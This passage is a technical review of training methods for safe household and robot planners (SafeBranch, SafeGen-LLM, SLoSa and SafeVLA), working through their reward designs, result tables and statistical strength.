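The planner now assigns the safe action a higher probability than the unsafe one, but the pair's update is almost as strong as before. Its strength, $\sigma(-\beta g)$, has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.47. For it to fall to 0.10, $g$ would have to reach 22, which would require the ratio of the two probabilities to change by a factor of more than three billion from its starting value. The loss therefore gives little indication of when to stop training.

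Too much training on these pairs could interfere with the task itself. The fan pair makes the planner less likely to wipe the fan while it is on, but the planner still has to wipe it once it is off. The two situations differ only in the state of the fan and one more line in the history. If the planner doesn't distinguish them well, it may become less likely to wipe the fan even when it is off. Similarly, pairs that reject DONE while the sink is running could make a planner slow to end a task when everything is off.

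### Results on the 32 test tasks

Lee and colleagues tested each trained planner without a critic. The table converts success rate (SR) and safe success rate (SSR) into numbers of tasks and gives the reported rates in brackets.

| Training | Tasks finished (SR) | Finished safely (SSR) | Safety recall (SRec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 (0.656) | 1 (0.031) | 0.273 |
| SFT only | 19 (0.594) | 7 (0.219) | 0.422 |
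| DPO on whole runs | 21 (0.656) | 0 (0.000) | 0.256 |
| DPO on whole runs, both successful | 19 (0.594) | 0 (0.000) | 0.333 |
| BranchPO without SFT | 21 (0.656) | 8 (0.250) | 0.488 |
| SafeBranch (SFT, then BranchPO) | 19 (0.594) | 9 (0.281) | 0.467 |

SafeBranch raised the number of safe completions from one to nine, while the number of completed tasks fell by two. The trained planner was still unsafe in more than half of the tasks it completed. (An untrained planner with GPT-4o checking every step completed 13 tasks safely.)

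Of the 23 tasks that the SafeBranch planner did not complete safely, it failed to finish 13 and finished 10 with a violation. In nine of those 10, a hazard remained at the end. Residual hazards also caused most of the triggers during data collection, so the training data should have covered this most common remaining fault well.

The prompt may be part of the reason, because one of its rules is to output DONE if the task is already complete. In the fan-cleaning run, the task is complete when the dust is gone, so a planner that follows this rule stops with the sink running. SafeBranch trains the planner to go against this rule, which is still in its prompt. None of the rules that Lee and colleagues print mentions hazards, but they omit some of the rules.

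In a breakdown by hazard, the SafeBranch planner met six of eight chemical conditions, nine of 21 for collision and tripping, one of six for fire, and neither of the two for electric shock. These numbers are too small to rank the categories, but they give little reason to think that the planner reliably turns off a stove or other appliance. The full breakdown adds up to 20 of 50 conditions, a recall of 0.400, but the main table reports 0.467.

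### A peach and a dirty plate

A simple example helps explain why the other methods might do worse. Suppose the planner has to put a peach on a muddy plate and has a dry rag. In this simulator, wiping off mud requires a wet rag, so the safe next command is to soak the rag.

SFT raises the probability of soaking the rag in this situation, but its loss contains no term for the mistake of putting the peach straight onto the mud. That command may remain the planner's second choice, and the planner may issue it if the next plate looks a little different.

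Whole-run DPO includes the mistake, but trains on it together with every other step. In the safe run, the planner soaks the rag, wipes the plate and puts the peach on it. In the unsafe run, it immediately puts the peach on the unwiped plate. The command to place the peach appears in both runs, so training raises its probability in the safe run and lowers it in the unsafe one. The two cases differ only in the history and the state of the plate, and the loss does not single out either difference.

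Training on the unsafe run also discourages harmless steps, such as opening the cabinet to get the plate. If each run has six commands, the loss sums 12 terms, and at most two of them concern the choice between soaking the rag and placing the peach. Requiring both runs to finish the task does not solve this, because their steps still differ.

A branch pair contains only that choice. Both outputs follow the same history and pictures, but the rejected one places the peach and the preferred one soaks the rag. If the planner suggested wiping with the dry rag instead of soaking it, the judge should discard the pair because the command cannot run. One pair may not be enough, because the planner still has to wipe the plate after soaking the rag. If it places the peach instead, the process condition fails again and the software can create a second pair.

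The test results for whole-run DPO fit this account. Neither version of whole-run DPO completed any task safely, although it used the same loss as BranchPO and a similar amount of data from the same planner. Lee and colleagues also trained on their branch pairs with a different preference loss, APO-zero, which also beat the untrained planner on safe success. Both findings suggest that how the pairs are built matters more than which loss is used.

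The advantage over SFT is much less certain. SFT on the safe actions achieved seven of the nine safe completions without using the rejected actions. According to the appendix, its data also included correct steps from around each critical moment, which may have helped.

### What happens when the advice stays in the prompt

Lee and colleagues trained a second set of planners with the critic's guidance left in the prompt, to test whether deleting it matters. The training data were otherwise identical, and no planner received guidance during evaluation. Each cell gives SR / SSR / SRec.

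| Training | Advice deleted | Advice kept |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.594 / 0.219 / 0.422 | 0.714 / 0.000 / 0.270 |
| BranchPO without SFT | 0.656 / 0.250 / 0.488 | 0.600 / 0.133 / 0.409 |
| SafeBranch | 0.594 / 0.281 / 0.467 | 0.690 / 0.138 / 0.425 |

With SFT, keeping the advice during training eliminated the safety gain, and recall returned to the level of the untrained planner. The planner had learned to follow advice but received none in the test. The full method lost less. Safe success halved, but recall dropped only from 0.467 to 0.425. Learning from pairs evidently carried some of the safe behaviour over to the test, even when the advice was present during training.

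On the fan-cleaning task, the planner trained with advice again proposed wiping the running fan, while the SafeBranch planner turned the fan off first. In another trace on this task, the planner trained with advice cited "Step Guidance" to turn off the fan, although its prompt contained no such guidance. It had apparently memorized the rule along with the wording of its training prompts.

The scores on the 32 test tasks are better evidence than the fan example that SafeBranch planners have learned a general principle, because no training pair came from those tasks. In the fan example, Lee and colleagues describe the unsafe wipe as one that training had rejected, so the planner was repeating a correction in a situation it had trained on.

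### Longer training

The best SafeBranch planner is the earliest one that Lee and colleagues report. Safety and task success both declined as BranchPO continued.

| BranchPO training step | Finished safely (SSR) | Finished (SR) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.1% | 59.4% |
| 50 | 16.1% | 58.1% |
| 70 | 13.8% | 55.2% |
| 90 | 10.0% | 63.3% |
| 110 | 13.8% | 51.7% |
| 130 | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| Last reported | 3.4% | 31.0% |

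Twenty training steps after its best result, the planner had lost over 40% of its safe success rate. With further training, safe success had fallen back to the untrained level by the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and task success was less than half of what it had been before training.

Training with SFT alone was also unstable. The planner completed 19 tasks at step 30 but only three at step 60. All three were safe, so reporting safe completions as a share of completed tasks would have given the step-60 planner a score of 100%.

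BranchPO without the SFT stage did not decline in this way. It reached eight safe completions at step 90 and still had six at step 210, with 19 tasks completed. Both versions used the same loss, so the loss's persistent push cannot by itself explain why the full method declined. SFT may leave the planner fragile, so that further training damages it, but Lee and colleagues do not test this. A peak of eight that mostly lasts would be easier to use in practice than a peak of nine that soon disappears.

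The later rows also come from incomplete tests, evidently because a few runs dropped out. An SSR of 16.1% does not match any whole number of tasks out of 32, but it equals five out of 31. The other results from step 50 onwards fit totals of 29 or 30 tasks, and those for planners trained with advice fit totals of 28 to 30. The missing tasks are too few to explain the whole decline, but they could change a small difference between two rows.

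### How strong the evidence is

The improvement over the untrained planner is probably real. If two equally safe planners completed ten tasks safely between them, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 1% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). The evidence of an improvement over SFT is far weaker, because two equally good methods with 16 safe completions between them would differ by two or more about 77% of the time.

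The margins of error on each score are also wide. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For the untrained planner's one safe completion in 32, the usual formula gives a range from −3% to 9%, even though a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, a better method for small samples, gives mostly overlapping ranges of 16% to 45% for SafeBranch and 11% to 39% for SFT.

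These calculations account only for chance in which tasks were included in the test. Training also involves chance, and Lee and colleagues report one training run for each method, so another random seed might reverse the order of SafeBranch and SFT.

They also used the same 32 tasks to choose the best checkpoint and to report the result, which tends to inflate scores. If five checkpoints each had a true safe-completion rate of 20% and their results varied independently, the best of the five would safely complete about nine of the 32 tasks (28%) on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, because every checkpoint faced the same tasks and their results would vary together. SFT and the other trained planners benefited from the same selection procedure, so it distorts the comparison between methods less than the absolute scores.

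The SafeBranch evaluation lacks a useful control, the same untrained model with a simple safety reminder in its prompt. In tests by Lu and colleagues, an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a recall of 67.9% when it had to reason about hazards first. The trained SafeBranch planner had a recall of 46.7%, but the models, prompts and sets of tasks differ, so this doesn't show that prompting works better than training. It is still unclear how much of SafeBranch's gain a few extra sentences in the prompt could have provided.

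The closest test Lee and colleagues ran suggests the answer may be "not much". They had the untrained planner review each of its proposals against a list of hazard types and try again if it found a problem. Its safe success rate was only 0.071, with a recall of 0.333. But that procedure checks proposed actions for danger, and may be poor at noticing a sink that has been running since the first step.

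The code is public, so other groups can repeat the experiment. However, they cannot easily check the published results, because Lee and colleagues did not release the training pairs, run logs or trained models.

Using the method outside a simulator would be even harder. It needs a program that recognizes each hazard and a way to restore the room exactly, which is impossible after a kitchen fire. Lee and colleagues suggest that a human operator could stop a real robot before an unsafe action and supply the safe alternative, which would give a pair without rewinding. For a hazard that is easy to reverse, such as a running tap, the operator could reset the scene by hand. They have not yet tried either approach on a physical robot.

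## SafeGen-LLM and SLoSa, which reward plans that pass a formal check

Safe-Align and SafeBranch both train on pairs, which requires a safe and an unsafe version of each plan or action. Training can skip the pairs if a program can judge any plan. The planner writes several plans for a task, the program scores them, and GRPO makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) and *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) both train planners this way, and their teams share three members. Their scoring program is a *verifier*, which checks whether each action in a plan is possible, whether the plan obeys a list of formal safety rules, and whether it reaches the goal.

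### Writing "turn it off after use" as a formula

A verifier can apply a safety rule only if the rule has one exact meaning. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, write their rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how a situation changes over time. They test planners and do not train any, but their oven rule is a good example of a protective step in checkable form:

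$$\mathbf{G}(\text{OvenOn} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{OvenOff}).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment of the run", the arrow means "if … then", and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at that moment or a later one". The formula therefore means that whenever the oven is on, it must later be off.

For a plan that ends, this rule is a termination condition, so the verifier only has to check the last state. This assumes that the oven is always either on or off. If it is on in the last state, the formula is false because there is no later state in which it could be off. If it is off in the last state, the formula is true because every earlier state with the oven on is followed by a state with it off.

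The formula sets no deadline, so a planner that takes out the food, cleans the bathroom and then turns off the oven has obeyed it. Zhan and colleagues also write a version with a ten-minute limit, but they leave timed rules out of their tests because current household simulators do not track time well enough.

Two experts labelled types of object by hazard, so that ovens, stoves and microwaves all count as dangerous appliances. Four experts wrote general templates, such as "if a dangerous appliance is on, it must eventually be off", and a program fills in the objects in the scene, so nobody had to write a separate rule for each appliance. Language models can also help write the formulas. When Zhan and colleagues gave models rules in plain English, four large ones, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, wrote an equivalent formula for about 95 to 99% of the ordering rules, which include the oven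 rule, but for only 37 to 79% of the rules that forbid a state.

A formal rule can also contradict the task's goals. In *SENTINEL*, the goal states for the sample task "cook some food" include the oven being on, but a rule requires the oven to be off later. If the goal has to hold at the end, as the prompt suggests, no plan can satisfy both. Developers have to correct such goals before training on these tasks.

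A formal check is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. In the same study, a language model judge recognized 95% of the safe runs but failed to identify the hazard correctly in nearly 83% of the unsafe ones. A planner trained against this judge would often receive the reward for a safe plan even when it left the oven on.

### The planning problems

SafeGen-LLM and SLoSa take their main tasks from a different tradition. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard format for giving planning problems to search programs. It lists the conditions under which each action is possible and the changes the action makes, along with the starting state and the goal. A later version, PDDL3, adds constraints on the whole run:

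| Constraint | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `always` | Must hold in every state | No block ever rests on a fragile block |
| `sometime` | Must happen at some point | The robot completes an inspection |
| `sometime-before` | One event must come before another | Tighten nut 1 before nut 2 |
| `at-most-once` | May happen only once | A worker enters the tool shed no more than once |

The problems come from four simple domains, none of which is set in a home. In Blocksworld the planner stacks blocks, in Ferry it ships cars between locations, in Grippers it carries objects between rooms, and in Spanner it collects tools and tightens nuts.

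PDDL3 also has a `sometime-after` constraint, which would express the oven rule directly, but neither study describes a rule of that kind. The constraint closest to a protective step is SLoSa's "mandatory inspection", which requires an action that the goal alone would not. Most of the other constraints restrict the order of actions or the equipment the robot may use.

### Imitation first, then the verifier's verdict

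Both studies begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SafeGen-LLM used a search program, OPTIC, to solve the constrained problems and a checking program, VAL, to confirm each solution, then trained the planner to imitate the confirmed plans. SLoSa did the same, but for a fifth of the problems Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini propose plans and kept those that passed the verifier.

In the GRPO stage, the planner receives new problems without solutions. It samples eight plans per problem in SafeGen-LLM and four in SLoSa, and the verifier's result for each plan determines its reward. Both studies start with easier problems and gradually add harder ones. The planners are small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so that they can run on a robot's own computer, which is a goal of SLoSa in particular.

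### Keeping only the constraints that matter

A safety rule teaches a planner little if the planner would have obeyed it anyway. SLoSa therefore filters its training problems. A search program first solves a problem $P_0$ without any safety rule, which gives an ordinary plan $\tau_0$. Xu and colleagues then add a constraint to make a new problem $P_c$, and a search program solves that as well, giving $\tau_c$. If $V(P, \tau)$ is the verifier's verdict on plan $\tau$ for problem $P$, they keep the new problem only when

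$$V(P_0, \tau_0) = \text{success}, \quad V(P_c, \tau_0) = \text{safety violation}, \quad V(P_c, \tau_c) = \text{success}.$$

The ordinary plan has to break the rule, and some other plan has to obey it and still reach the goal.

The stove rule would pass this test because the ordinary plan for noodles ends with the stove on, and adding one command makes that plan safe. A rule against putting noodles in the washing machine would fail because the ordinary plan never does that. The filter would also remove the *SENTINEL* task whose goal requires the oven to be on, since no plan can satisfy it.

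The filter doesn't test whether a rule prevents harm, though. In the Spanner problems, if the search program happens to tighten nut 2 first, "nut 1 before nut 2" counts as a useful constraint. If it tightens nut 1 first, the filter discards that constraint and would accept its opposite. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the test depends on the ordinary plan they start from and doesn't cover every real hazard.

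To measure the filter's effect, they trained Qwen3-4B with SFT on three equal-sized sets of plans. The table converts their percentages into numbers of plans. I assumed they used their usual 200 test prompts, and the percentages are consistent with that.

| Training plans | Reached the goal | Reached it but broke a rule | Reached it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraints | 35 | 28 | 7 |
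| Constraints, half of which change the plan | 112 | 6 | 106 |
| Only constraints that change the plan | 119 | 1 | 118 |

Training on constrained problems made a large difference. Part of the gain came from better ordinary planning, since the planner in the first row reached the goal in only 35 cases even when violations are ignored. That planner had probably never been trained on prompts with constraints. The filter accounts for the increase from 106 to 118, and the reported margins of error for those two results overlap. Plans with violations fell from six to one, an improvement of only five plans.

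### The reward

SLoSa's verifier runs its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, with five possible outcomes. SafeGen-LLM uses the same five outcomes but ranks a safety violation below an impossible action.

| Outcome | SLoSa reward | SafeGen-LLM reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable output | −1 | −1 |
| Impossible action | −0.9 to −0.7 | −0.6 to −0.3 |
| Safety violation | −0.6 to −0.4 | −0.9 to −0.6 |
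| Safe, but goal missed | −0.3 to −0.1 | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| Safe and successful | 1 | 1 |

The ranges exist because a simple pass or fail would give GRPO nothing to compare when every plan in a group fails. SLoSa places a failed plan within its range according to how close it came to the goal. Let $d_{init}$ be the length of the shortest plan from the starting state to the goal, and $d_{res}$ the length of the shortest plan from the state where the verifier stops to assess the failure. For an impossible action, that is the state just before it. For a missed goal, it is the last state, and so it is for a safety rule that the verifier can judge only at the end. Progress is

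$$\phi = \frac{d_{init} - d_{res}}{d_{init} + d_{res} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the range for the failure runs from $\ell$ to $h$, the reward is

$$r = \ell + (h - \ell)\,\frac{\phi + 1}{2}.$$

A plan that ends at the goal has $\phi = 1$ and gets the highest reward in its range. A plan that ends as far from the goal as it began has $\phi = 0$ and gets the reward in the middle of the range. A search program calculates these distances. If it cannot find a route in time, the plan gets the lowest reward in the range.

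SafeGen-LLM measures progress more crudely than SLoSa. If a plan violates a safety rule or includes an impossible action, SafeGen-LLM divides the number of the step where the plan first fails by the length of the reference solution. A plan can therefore score better by making harmless but useless moves before it fails. SLoSa's formula gives no credit for these moves because they do not bring the plan closer to the goal.

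Fan and colleagues also state that a worse type of failure always scores lower than a milder one, but their score ranges overlap. A plan that attempts an impossible action near the end can score −0.3, while a safe plan that achieves none of its goal scores −0.4.

### When an idle plan beats a finished one

SLoSa's reward has an awkward consequence when applied to household chores. In the noodle example, suppose a safety rule requires the stove to be off at the end. Reaching the goal takes four commands: fill the pot, put it on the stove, switch on the stove and add the noodles, so $d_{init}$ is 4.

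Suppose the planner issues these four commands and stops. The goal is reached, so $d_{res} = 0$ and $\phi = 1$, but the stove is on and the verdict is a safety violation. The reward is

$$-0.6 + 0.2 \times \frac{1 + 1}{2} = -0.4.$$

Now suppose that the planner opens a cupboard, closes it and stops. The plan is safe and achieves nothing. All four commands remain, so $\phi = 0$ and the reward is

$$-0.3 + 0.2 \times \frac{0 + 1}{2} = -0.2.$$

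The idle plan scores higher than the finished plan that leaves the stove on. This doesn't depend on the details of the task, because the worst score for a safe plan that misses the goal (−0.3) is above the best score for an unsafe plan (−0.4). SafeGen-LLM also ranks the idle plan higher, giving it at least −0.4 and the finished plan at most −0.6.

GRPO then turns this small difference into a strong push. The table shows two groups of four sampled plans.

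| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Three finish unsafely, one is idle | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.2 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| Two finish unsafely, one is idle, one is safe and successful | −0.4, −0.4, −0.2, 1 | −0.69, −0.69, −0.34, +1.71 |

In the first group, training makes idleness more likely. The gap of 0.2 has the same effect as the full extra point for turning off the stove in the earlier noodle example, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. (The +1.73 comes from dividing by the group's own standard deviation. Some software uses the slightly larger sample standard deviation, which gives +1.5.)

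One safe and successful plan changes the outcome. In the second group it receives the only positive advantage, and idleness becomes less likely.

The ordering itself is hard to call a mistake. Leaving the noodles uncooked is better than leaving a burner on, and reversing the two ranges would reward the planner more for leaving the burner on. But the finished plan needs only one more command, while the idle plan needs five. The reward does not reflect this difference because the ranges don't overlap and the distance formula counts only steps towards the goal, not the step that would satisfy the safety rule.

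This makes the results depend heavily on the SFT stage. If a planner's samples finish unsafely 85% of the time, are idle 10% of the time and succeed safely 5% of the time, about 29% of its groups of four will mix idle and unsafe plans with no safe success, and those groups reinforce idleness. Only 19% will contain a safe success. If SFT first raises safe success to 60% and cuts unsafe finishes to 30%, groups that reinforce idleness drop to about 2%, and 97% contain a safe success (in 13% of groups all four plans succeed, so there is nothing to learn from them). SFT therefore has to teach the protective step as well as the format of a plan. An average success rate of 60% can also include chores where the planner almost never succeeds safely, and training could still reinforce idleness on those chores.

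SLoSa's published runs had little exposure to this problem. After SFT, its planners succeeded in about three fifths to two thirds of tests, and at most 1% of their plans broke a safety rule. Household planners start from a much worse position. Even GPT-4o, when given only a general safety reminder, broke a safety condition in more than half of the *IS-Bench* tasks it finished.

### Results by training stage

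In both studies, a plan succeeds only if it reaches the goal and obeys the safety rules, so the success rate corresponds to a safe success rate. Each study used 200 test cases. All figures are percentages, and those for SafeGen-LLM are averages over the four domains.

| Planner | Success: untrained | After SFT | After GRPO | Safety violations: SFT → GRPO | Impossible actions: SFT → GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
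| SLoSa, Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 59.0 | 70.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 36.5 → 25.0 |
| SLoSa, Llama-8B | 0.0 | 62.0 | 74.0 | 1.0 → 0.0 | 30.5 → 18.0 |
| SLoSa, Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 67.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 30.5 → 22.0 |
| SafeGen-LLM, Llama-8B | 0.0 | 72.0 | 85.5 | 6.5 → 2.0 | 18.0 → 11.0 |
| SafeGen-LLM, Qwen3-14B | 1.0 | 87.0 | 95.5 | 4.0 → 0.5 | 8.0 → 4.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and much of that comes from the model learning to write plans in the required format. In SLoSa, the verifier could not parse 98.5% of Qwen3-4B's outputs before training.

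GRPO raises success by 8.5 to 13.5 points in every case, across two studies and several models. In SLoSa, however, hardly any of the gain comes from better safety. Qwen3-4B's success rose by 11.5 points and its impossible actions fell by the same amount, while its safety violations stayed at one plan in 200.

The low violation rates may also overstate how safe the planners are. SLoSa's verifier stops at the first impossible action and never applies the safety rules to a plan that contains one. After GRPO, this excludes 18 to 25% of the plans from the safety check. Some of them might have broken a safety rule if the planner had avoided the earlier error.

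SafeGen-LLM offers better evidence that the verifier's reward can reduce violations. GRPO cut the number of plans with violations from 13 to 4 for Llama-8B and from 8 to 1 for Qwen3-14B. The largest change was in Ferry, where Llama-8B went from eight violations in 50 problems to two. Mistral-7B, trained only on Blocksworld, went from 10% violations to 4% and from 66% success to 82%. These are small numbers from single training runs, but violations fell for all three models.

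SLoSa's comparison with much larger models gives only weak support to Xu and colleagues' view that scale cannot replace safety training. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 26.5% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31.0%, but both failed mainly by proposing impossible actions (73.0% and 55.5% of plans). They also had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, which is a severe handicap on puzzles of this kind. In SafeGen-LLM's test of running times, GPT-5.2 solved all 96 of the large Blocksworld and Grippers problems, taking about 100 seconds for each.

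OPTIC, an ordinary search program, had already solved every test problem in SafeGen-LLM, because Fan and colleagues used it to make sure that the problems had solutions. The best trained planner scores 95.5% on the same test. The argument for a trained planner is that search becomes slow on large problems and needs its input in a strict format. OPTIC solved only 22 of the 48 large Blocksworld problems within five minutes, but the trained planners were not tested on those, which were beyond what the small models could handle.

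After training, a verifier can also reject bad plans before the robot acts. With up to three rounds of checking, SLoSa's Llama-8B planner reached 77.5% success after GRPO and 68.0% after SFT alone. The untrained model reached 0.5%, so checking did not make up for the lack of training.

### The household tests

Xu and colleagues also trained separate Qwen3-4B planners for adapted versions of VirtualHome and ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household chores. These are the tests most relevant to protective steps. They report that SFT substantially improved success in both simulators and that GRPO improved it further, but they publish no scores and the cells of the results table are empty, so readers can't tell how large the gains were.

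The tests are also easier than a real home in that the planner receives a complete description of the scene. The planner writes its whole plan at once and gets no feedback while the robot acts.

The printed examples raise a more basic doubt about whether the rules make a home safer. In VirtualHome, the planner has to put salmon in the refrigerator, and the safety rule requires it to open the refrigerator before picking up the salmon. In ALFWorld, it has to put a clock and a laptop on a table, and the rule requires it to place the laptop first, which doesn't seem to prevent any accident. Both examples test whether a planner can reorder its actions to satisfy a constraint. That skill is useful, but a planner that fails these tests leaves no hazard in the home.

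Passing the formal check does not guarantee that the robot can carry out the plan either. In 30 Blocksworld trials with a real robot arm, the verifier accepted 19 of the GRPO planner's plans, and the arm completed 14 of them. In the other five, it misplaced a block or could not reach high enough. *SENTINEL* describes a similar household case, in which a robot picks up a wine bottle and then opens an overhead cabinet. The commands look safe, but the robot caused a collision in the simulator.

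### The safety rules are in the prompt

SafeGen-LLM's prompt contains the full planning problem, including its safety constraints, and an instruction to satisfy all of them. SLoSa's planner evidently sees the rules too. The paper does not print its prompts, but Xu and colleagues build each one from the constrained problem and count violations of the "supplied" constraints. For the robot arm, a person describes the safety constraints in words.

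Both studies therefore measure how well planners obey stated rules. They give planners the exact conditions, which corresponds to the setting in *IS-Bench* where untrained models already do best. In SLoSa's test, the untrained models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 together produced about 123 plans that the verifier could run to the end, and only one of those broke a safety rule. These two models needed help with planning much more than with obeying the rules.

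In *SENTINEL*, Zhan and colleagues had models plan 91 VirtualHome tasks, once with the safety formulas in the prompt and once with no safety information. Without the formulas, the share of plans that were both safe and successful fell from 88.8% to 78.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 84.6% to 76.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. It fell by 5.4 points for GPT-5 and 3.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even without the formulas, the models included many of the protective steps, more often than the *IS-Bench* results would suggest.

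The recipe could in principle train planners to do this better. Researchers would delete the rules from the prompt but keep them in the verifier, much as SafeBranch deletes the critic's advice before training. A planner that turned off the stove would then earn the higher reward without having been told to do so. This would work only for rules that a planner could infer. Nothing about a laptop and a clock indicates which should go on the table first, so a planner without the rule could do no better than chance, and GRPO would reward luck. By contrast, the description of the kitchen shows that a burner is still on when the noodles are done, and the reason to turn it off is common knowledge. This training would need a few hundred rules like the stove rule, and goals that don't require the hazard.

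## SafeVLA and side-effect penalties, which charge for unsafe or unrequested changes

SafeGen-LLM and SLoSa give a plan its full reward only if it obeys every rule on a list. Training can instead reward the task separately and subtract a penalty for harm. In SafeVLA, the penalty covers five kinds of unsafe event, mostly collisions. Side-effect penalties need no list of hazards, because they apply to changes to the home that the task did not require. Both methods are meant mainly to keep robots from causing damage, which is a different skill from remembering protective steps such as turning off the stove.

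### A limit on the average cost

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, train a vision-language-action model, whose outputs are movements such as "move ahead". They use *constrained reinforcement learning*, in which the model should earn as much task reward as possible while its average safety cost stays under a limit. If $J_R$ is the expected task reward per run, $J_C$ the expected safety cost and $b$ the limit, the aim is

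$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le b.$$

To enforce the limit, the training software puts a price $\lambda$ on each unit of cost and trains the model to maximize $J_R - \lambda J_C$. It also adjusts the price as training goes on:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C - b).$$

The penalty weight (a *Lagrange multiplier*) rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when the average cost is below it, but the weight never goes below zero. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the weight changes.

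Zhang and colleagues start $\lambda$ at 0.001 and set $\alpha$ to 0.035. For the task of finding an object, training for task success alone led to a cost of about 11.6 per run, and they set the limit at 20% of that, or 2.32. Suppose the robot's first runs cost 12 on average and the next ones cost 2. The two updates are

$$\lambda_1 = 0.001 + 0.035 \times (12 - 2.32) = 0.340,$$
$$\lambda_2 = 0.340 + 0.035 \times (2 - 2.32) = 0.329.$$

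A shortcut that earns 0.2 extra reward but causes one collision is worth taking at the starting penalty, but gives a net loss of 0.14 once the penalty reaches 0.340. In the actual training, the safety cost usually fell below the limit within about the first million of 15 million steps, and task success continued to improve slowly after that.

With an adjustable penalty, the researchers also don't have to guess how large it should be. Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed penalties, and none that kept unsafe behavior under the limit matched the adjustable penalty's success rate.

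A limit on the average still permits a lot of unsafe behaviour. The general formulation allows a separate limit for each type of event, but the training formulas add all types together and apply one penalty weight to the total. If a burner left on counted as one event, a robot could leave it on after every meal and stay within the limit of 2.32, as long as it averaged no more than 1.32 collisions. *VLSA* (2025) makes the related criticism that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective and includes no mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot is acting. A separate limit for burners, set close to zero, would address the burner problem but would not provide that mechanism.

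### What SafeVLA counts as a cost

Each event adds 1 to the cost of a run, even if the robot is bumping into the same wall again. The table shows the average cost per run for SafeVLA and for FLaRe, an earlier method that trains the same starting model for task success alone. The totals suggest these figures come from the object-finding task.

| Event | What triggers the cost | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
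| Corner | Colliding or getting stuck in a confined space | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | Hitting something the robot saw earlier but cannot see now | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collection | Damaging fragile items near the target | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | Making a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on a table edge | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | Interacting with something hazardous, such as an active stovetop | 0.020 | 0.065 |
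| **Total** | | **12.010** | **1.770** |

Corners and blind spots make up 96% of FLaRe's cost, so almost all of the improvement comes from bumping into fewer things. Zhang and colleagues describe substantial reductions in every category, but SafeVLA's cost for dangerous equipment is higher than FLaRe's, though lower than the starting model's 0.218. The SafeVLA and FLaRe figures fit a test of 200 runs, which would mean 13 events for SafeVLA and four for FLaRe. That is too few to conclude that SafeVLA made robots worse around stoves than FLaRe did, but it is no evidence that SafeVLA made them better.

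### Results in simulated homes

The robot moves through computer-generated homes in the simulator AI2-THOR. Zhang and colleagues use 150,000 of these homes and deliberately include difficult features such as narrow corners and crowded shelves. The starting model is SPOC, which was trained by imitation and is unrelated to the planning study of the same name.

| Task | Success, FLaRe → SafeVLA | Cost per run, FLaRe → SafeVLA |
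|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% → 86.5% | 12.4 → 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% → 92.8% | 7.1 → 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% → 63.7% | 43.4 → 8.1 |

SafeVLA reports an 83.58% cost reduction in its abstract. This is the reduction in the sum of the three tasks' costs, and over two thirds of it comes from the last task. The reported 3.85% gain in success is relative and amounts to about three percentage points. Even after training, a robot that had to find and fetch an object caused about eight safety events per run.

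Adding a safety constraint did not reduce task success. A likely reason is that collisions interfere with the task. In FLaRe's runs, safety cost had a correlation of −0.39 with success, and a robot stuck in a corner will not find the object. Turning off a stove, by contrast, does not help with the noodles and takes an extra command, so this result gives little reason to expect that adding protective steps would also leave task success unchanged.

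Zhang and colleagues also tested instructions that the robots almost never completed. FLaRe's average safety cost rose to 71.7, while SafeVLA's was 2.2 because its robot tended to search cautiously for a while and then stop. Stopping is a good response when the robot might hit something, but it leaves a lit burner on.

According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), training with an adjustable penalty often leaves some violations or makes the robot overcautious. The paper instead trains the model to pursue the task where it is safe to do so and to recover when it gets close to an unsafe state. It reports a 57% lower safety cost on average and a success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's.

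### Adding a cost for the stove

SafeVLA's costs mostly train robots to avoid unsafe actions. A robot that cooks and leaves the burner on causes none of the five events that incur a cost. If it goes back to turn the burner off, it may incur the dangerous-equipment cost, because that rule forbids interacting with an active stovetop. Lee and colleagues did not compare SafeBranch with SafeVLA because they would have had to define new costs for the varied hazards in *IS-Bench*.

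The training method itself could handle such a cost. Suppose the robot pays 1 if a burner is on when it declares the task done. In the earlier cooking example, the extra command to turn off the stove lowers the discounted reward by about 0.01, so a price of that size is enough to make the command worthwhile. If the planner always leaves the burner on and the limit is 0.1, the first update already raises the price to

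$$0.001 + 0.035 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.0325.$$

The penalty has to apply only at the end of the task, because penalizing every moment that a burner is on would penalize cooking. As with GRPO, training can reinforce turning off the stove only if the planner sometimes does it.

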